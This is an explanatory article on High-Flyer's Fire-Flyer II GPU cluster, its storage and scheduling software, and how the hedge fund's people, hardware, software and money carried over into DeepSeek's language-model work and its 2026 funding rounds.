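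On Fire-Flyer II, 3FS spreads files over 2,880 solid-state drives in 180 storage machines. It keeps two copies of everything, so about half of the 44 petabytes of raw capacity that Lockwood calculates is usable. An and colleagues measured a total read speed of 8 terabytes per second, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Storage traffic uses the same network as the gradients, which saves the cost of a second network. The engineers assigned each kind of traffic to its own virtual lane to keep them from blocking one another.

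The researchers share the GPUs through a scheduler called the HAI Platform. It uses time-sharing because fixed shares would leave one team's machines idle while another team waited. When the cluster is busy and another job needs the machines, the scheduler can send a running job an interrupt signal. The job then saves its parameters and the state of its training algorithm, and notifies the scheduler that it is ready to stop. When machines become free, it loads the saved file and continues. The scheduler assigns whole machines, which encourages researchers to write programs that use all eight GPUs in each one.

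The researchers' programs have to be able to save their progress and resume later. In an example by 小杞 in *hfai.checkpoint*, the program first looks for a saved file, skips the training steps it has already done, and can save after each new step. In *hfai.pl*, Freja shows how to automate this for users of a popular training toolkit. Saving is quick because 3FS accepts more than 10 gibibytes per second from each machine. Regular saving also limits the damage from hardware failures, since a program that saves every five minutes loses at most five minutes of work in a crash.

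High-Flyer reports that in 2022 the cluster ran 1.35 million tasks for a total of 56.74 million GPU hours, with average occupancy of at least 96%. That total is equivalent to about 6,500 GPUs running all year, or only 65% of a 10,000-GPU cluster. The likely explanation is that the cluster expanded during the year. If it had 5,000 GPUs until late August and 10,000 after that, 96% occupancy would give almost exactly the reported total. Occupancy only shows that a GPU was assigned to a job, and the GPU may have spent part of that time waiting for data.

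The average task used 42 GPU hours, equivalent to running one eight-GPU machine for a little over five hours. Most of the work must have been fairly small experiments.

### Research outside trading

In 2022, High-Flyer gave 15.33 million idle GPU hours to research support, which was 27% of that year's GPU hours and equivalent to 1,750 GPUs running all year. At least some of this capacity probably went to people outside the firm, since from April outsiders could apply for accounts and reach the cluster over a private connection. By December the company had released its training software to outside researchers and developers, according to High-Flyer's *hfai 心法总章* (2022).

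One of High-Flyer AI's own projects was OpenCastKit, weather-forecasting software that contains versions of FourCastNet and GraphCast, two neural networks that other groups had designed to predict global weather from past data. According to ecosyste.ms, the project's code repository dates to June 2022. Instructions on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing site, show how to train the GraphCast version on 256 of Fire-Flyer's A100s. High-Flyer AI described the results as comparable with those of the European weather centre's physics-based forecasting system, and published a demonstration with daily updates.

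High-Flyer AI's *hfai-models* collection is much broader. It includes AlphaFold2 for predicting the shapes of proteins, two networks that help self-driving cars map their surroundings, an image generator, and the language models BERT and GPT-2. Only one entry, a set of models for forecasting time series, has an obvious use in trading. Most of the models are other people's designs that High-Flyer AI adapted to run faster on its cluster, so the collection is better evidence of engineering skill than of new ideas in AI. But it shows that the unit was working on much more than stocks before DeepSeek existed.

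### Did the fund need so many GPUs?

Lu and Liang gave different reasons for the spending. Lu said in 2020 that the computers sped up strategy development, made larger models possible and would later allow faster trading. Liang said in 2023 that a few cards would be enough for purely quantitative investing, which implies that nearly all of Fire-Flyer II was for something else. He said curiosity about what AI could do had mainly driven the firm, and compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

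The two accounts are easier to reconcile because a few GPUs may be enough to run a fund's trading models, while its researchers can use thousands to search for better ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team compares 1,000 versions of a model and trains each on ten different stretches of history. At 42 GPU hours per run, the 2022 average, this takes 420,000 GPU hours, or 48 GPUs for a year. A firm that did one such search every week would keep about 2,500 GPUs busy. Extra searching has diminishing returns, because the more versions a team tries on the same history, the more likely it is that the winner was just lucky.

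The usage figures don't show how much of this searching took place. Excluding the 27% for research support, the firm's own work used the equivalent of about 4,700 GPUs in 2022, but High-Flyer has not said how much of that went to trading and how much to other research. The two might also be hard to separate, since some of the questions Liang listed for Yu were about finance, such as whether a single paradigm could describe the entire market and whether the same paradigm would work elsewhere.

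Both men also had an audience in mind. In 2020 Lu still had funds to sell, and clients would rather hear that their fees pay for better returns. By 2023 Liang was recruiting researchers for DeepSeek, and talking about "curiosity" could help attract them. Liang's account has more support outside the interviews, since the company's stated purpose, the published models and the donated hours point to research beyond trading. But Lu's explanation probably holds for Fire-Flyer I, which the firm built just after its trading models had run out of computing power.

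Fire-Flyer II's cost of a billion yuan was less of an obstacle than it might seem, since it was about 1% of the assets High-Flyer managed at its peak in 2021. Liang said that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1% of the hardware's price each year, and that the firm had recovered a good deal of money by selling old cards second-hand. His estimate of running costs looks slightly low. An and colleagues put the cluster's power use at just over 3 megawatts. At an assumed price of 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about 16 million yuan a year, or 1.6% of the billion yuan.

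The design of the cluster High-Flyer built in 2021 suggests that the firm was not yet planning to train its own model the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and at 16 bytes each, training a model of that size would fill the memory of 70 of High-Flyer's A100s, not counting working space. The firm built the cluster for models less than a hundredth as large, with slow connections between the GPUs and only an option to improve them. Liang told Yu that after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it was clear that AI would need a great deal of computing power. That part of his explanation fits the hardware poorly, though he may well have concluded from GPT-3 that more computing was worth having.

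## What passed from the fund to DeepSeek

On 14 April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would put its resources into a new, independent research body to "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Rumours spread online that the firm wanted an AGI to trade stocks and that its fund managers would soon lose their jobs. Two days later Lu replied on WeChat that "AGI will not be used for trading stocks" and that it had more valuable uses (Xu, 2023, *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*).

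In May High-Flyer named the new organisation DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that it was a separate company because its large models had no direct connection with finance. In practice it was not fully separate, because High-Flyer supplied its computers and money and was going to lend it staff. Hiring had begun at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, but the team was still short of people.

### People and habits

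The best evidence that staff moved is in DeepSeek's papers. An and colleagues, who all list DeepSeek as their affiliation, thank High-Flyer staff for four years of work on Fire-Flyer II and single out High-Flyer AI's system team. That work began two years before DeepSeek existed, so some of the authors must have started it as High-Flyer employees. Part of the group then stayed together. Nine of the 15 people who wrote *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's later paper on the hardware behind its V3 language model, also wrote the Fire-Flyer paper, including Liang. The total number of people who moved is not public.

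Three early High-Flyer executives, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, have also been among DeepSeek's indirect shareholders. Their stakes don't show that they work on its models.

High-Flyer's approach to hiring also seems to have carried over. In 2023 Liang said the firm chose people for ability over experience, and that new graduates and people one or two years out of university held most of its core technical jobs. It took the same approach in sales, where one of its two main salespeople had previously traded in German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage. In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model was mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier, and that none had returned from overseas.

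Both descriptions come from Liang, though, and a new Chinese laboratory would probably have hired many young people anyway. Few people had experience building large language models in 2023, and most of them worked for American companies.

The evidence on management is more mixed. Lu said in 2020 that High-Flyer had no traditional portfolio managers, and in the interview translated by Pekingnology he described a "team-based production model". In 2023, Liang described a much looser firm. He said it had no KPIs (numerical performance targets), paid its salespeople no commission, and tried to give people important work and then leave them alone. It also had no written corporate culture, because he thought writing things down got in the way of innovation. Both accounts may be true, since a fund that trades every day needs reliable handovers between teams, but its researchers can still choose what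 to try.

DeepSeek resembles Liang's version more than Lu's. In 2024 Liang called it "entirely bottom-up", with no departments and no roles assigned in advance, although management directs resources to an idea once it shows promise. Anyone could use the training cluster without approval. High-Flyer AI's time-sharing scheduler probably makes this rule more practical, since a researcher trying something unplanned doesn't have to take machines from a bigger project for long.

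A transcript of Liang's closed-door meeting with potential investors in May 2026 may qualify this picture. It went viral in China that July, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. Feng (2026), in *Low profile, high AI ambition*, reports that the meeting lasted nearly four hours and that Liang kept returning to "restraint", by which he meant open-source models and low prices. According to the transcript, assigned work takes up at most half of employees' time. If this is accurate, DeepSeek now assigns more work than "entirely bottom-up" suggests, though its employees still have a lot of freedom for a company under commercial pressure. That freedom may be harder to preserve as the company grows. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September 2026 and was advertising 150 more positions, according to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026).

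### Fitting language models onto Fire-Flyer II

DeepSeek took over a cluster suited to small models, and its engineers had to adapt it. They added NVLink bridges, which carry 600 gigabytes per second between paired GPUs. This lets two GPUs split the arithmetic of a single layer, which requires constant exchange of data. High-Flyer AI had left out the bridges to save money and keep the machines stable. The concern about stability was reasonable, since NVLink faults later made up 42.57% of the GPU errors that An and colleagues counted over a year.

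Large models also have to be split by layer. In pipeline parallelism, one GPU computes the first few layers and passes the result to the next GPU. On Fire-Flyer II, eight GPUs share one network card, so they would slow each other down if they all sent their results at once. The engineers assigned the eight GPUs in a machine to different copies of the model so that they would use the card at different times.

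An and colleagues tested this setup with DeepSeekMoE-16B, an early DeepSeek language model with 16 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). All the experts must still be in memory during training. At about 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 256 gigabytes, more than six times the memory of one of the cluster's A100s, so the engineers split it into ten stages.

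| GPUs | Seconds per training step | Speed-up over 40 GPUs | Ideal speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.615 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 320 | 10.71 | 7.43 | 8 | 92.9% |
| 640 | 6.535 | 12.18 | 16 | 76.1% |

Parallel efficiency is the actual speed-up divided by the ideal one. It measures how well the work spreads over more machines, not how fast each GPU runs, because the baseline is 40 GPUs of the same cluster. The result at 320 GPUs is good, but efficiency was already falling at 640, a small part of the 10,000-GPU cluster. For another model, LLaMA-13B, An and colleagues report 91% efficiency from 64 to 512 GPUs, but their step times (64.118 and 9.717 seconds) imply only 82.5%. They conclude that the upgraded cluster meets the needs of "early-stage" language models, which seems fair.

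DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter V3 on different hardware, 2,048 of Nvidia's newer H800 GPUs. For that model, the fund passed on software and design ideas more than machines.

The clearest example is High-Flyer AI's file system, 3FS. V3's machines also read their data through 3FS, and DeepSeek released its code publicly in 2025. DeepSeek now also uses 3FS to keep the model's intermediate results on disk and reuse them when many users send text that begins the same way. An and colleagues write that this cuts the cost of serving language models by an order of magnitude.

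### From two networks to eight

V3's network design also has a traceable history, which the size limit of a two-layer network helps to explain. In a two-layer network of k-port switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for machines and half for links to the upper switches. There can be at most k lower switches, so the network has room for k × k/2 connections to machines. Fire-Flyer II used 40-port switches, which allowed 800 connections. This was too few for the whole cluster, so it used two linked networks.

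In 2024 An and colleagues were considering another way around the same limit. Each GPU would get its own network card, and the cards in a machine would connect to separate networks, called planes. With four planes and 128-port switches, the design supports 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 GPUs. V3's cluster used a version with eight planes and 64-port switches, enough for 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 GPUs. At full size, this version needs 40% fewer switches per connection than the three-layer network that Zhao and colleagues compare it with.

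However, DeepSeek connected only a little over 2,000 GPUs, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to policy and regulatory constraints. An ordinary two-layer network of 64-port switches can connect 2,048 GPUs, so at this size the planes probably saved few switches, if any. They still keep congestion in one plane from spreading to the others.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek name Fire-Flyer as an earlier example of the company's cost-saving approach. But V3 appeared in the same year as the Fire-Flyer paper, and what the Fire-Flyer group was "considering" may already have been under construction. DeepSeek also dropped some of Fire-Flyer's cost-saving measures. Each V3 machine has eight network cards for its eight GPUs, while each Fire-Flyer II machine has one. In V3's machines, NVLink also connects all the GPUs, and storage traffic has its own network.

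### Who paid for it

Liang called High-Flyer "one of our funders" in 2023. He said the fund had an adequate research budget and could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it donated to charity each year. He was also talking to other possible funders, but found that venture capitalists wanted a quick return, which didn't suit a company that put research first. In 2024 he said DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us", he said, and identified the problem as the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

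DeepSeek took no outside investment in its first three years, and High-Flyer paid for its research and computing, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). The total is not public. DeepSeek earned some income, but Liang said in 2024 that it priced its services slightly above cost, which would have paid for little of its research.

This arrangement ended in 2026, for two reasons according to Huxiu. The first was that other companies were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers, including a main author of its first language model and a core researcher on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's staff held share options, but without outside investors these had no market price to compare with a rival's cash offer. The second was that DeepSeek wanted to build its own data centres.

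DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion, according to JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Almost 40% of this outside round therefore came from DeepSeek's own founder. Some of his money may well have come from his earnings at High-Flyer, in which case the fund was still indirectly helping to finance DeepSeek.

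A much larger round followed in the autumn. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's figure of $15 billion, and Chinese reports give a roughly equal 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not commented on the terms, but Zheng's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports that company records from November show 31 new investors in a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, 105.5 billion would buy about 17.1%, so the records fit the press figures well.

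Liang kept control of DeepSeek. Apart from a state AI fund in the first round, the outside investors put their money into partnerships that Liang runs, and have no votes. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. In September it had not yet signed a formal agreement with a bank to prepare for the listing.

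High-Flyer could probably have kept covering DeepSeek's losses, but it could not have paid for the planned expansion. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, or about 1.2 billion at a yearly rate. A typical 1% fee on the 70 billion yuan that High-Flyer managed in January would bring in 700 million a year, and a share of clients' profits in a year like 2025 could add several billion. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek wants a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei can initially supply only about 16,000, so money has still not solved the chip shortage that Liang complained of in 2024.

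### Other explanations for DeepSeek's efficiency

US chip restrictions offer a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's low costs than thrift inherited from the hedge fund. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with American export rules, and its NVLink connections run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. Zhao and colleagues say that they avoided splitting single layers across GPUs when training V3 because these connections were too slow.

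They also limited each token in V3 to experts on at most four machines. V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 main experts, which are spread across eight machines in their example, so without the limit a token might have to cross the network eight times. With it, a token crosses at most four times, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs inside each machine. It is less clear that the export rules were behind this limit. Even with unrestricted chips, connections between machines are slower than NVLink, and by a wider margin, so the limit would still help.

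High-Flyer chose GPUs with slow connections in 2021 to save money, a year before the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China. Its engineers therefore already had experience working with slow connections when the restrictions forced them to. This is probably the best evidence that DeepSeek inherited engineering skill from the fund, though that skill came from running a cluster rather than from trading.

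It is also uncertain how scarce DeepSeek's chips were. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Dylan Patel's best guess that the company had access to more than 50,000 GPUs of the H800's generation. If he is right, the 2,048 used to train V3 were a small part of the total. DeepSeek's public figures are far lower than his estimate.

Some of DeepSeek's most important efficiency gains have no known connection with High-Flyer's trading. When a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention greatly compresses this data. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

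Liang said in 2024 that a young researcher had summarised how attention mechanisms were developing and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. High-Flyer's habits may have helped, because a stricter company might have turned the idea down, but the idea itself came from research on language models. The mixture-of-experts design is older than DeepSeek, which developed its own version. V3, which uses that version, needs about 250 billion operations per token in training, roughly a tenth of what LLaMA-3.1 405B needs.

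Similarities in method are weak evidence that trading models taught DeepSeek how to build language models. DeepSeek tests a new technique on small models before using it in a full training run, much as a fund would test a strategy before putting money into it, but testing on a small scale first is common sense, and most AI laboratories do it. High-Flyer AI's earlier work with language models is a more direct precedent, but it was part of the unit's research outside trading.

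Liang himself has not claimed that the fund's trading contributed much to DeepSeek. When asked in 2024 whether the fund's success was the reason for his optimism, he said that High-Flyer had strengthened the team's confidence in technology-driven innovation, but he did not mention any technique that DeepSeek had learned from the stock market.
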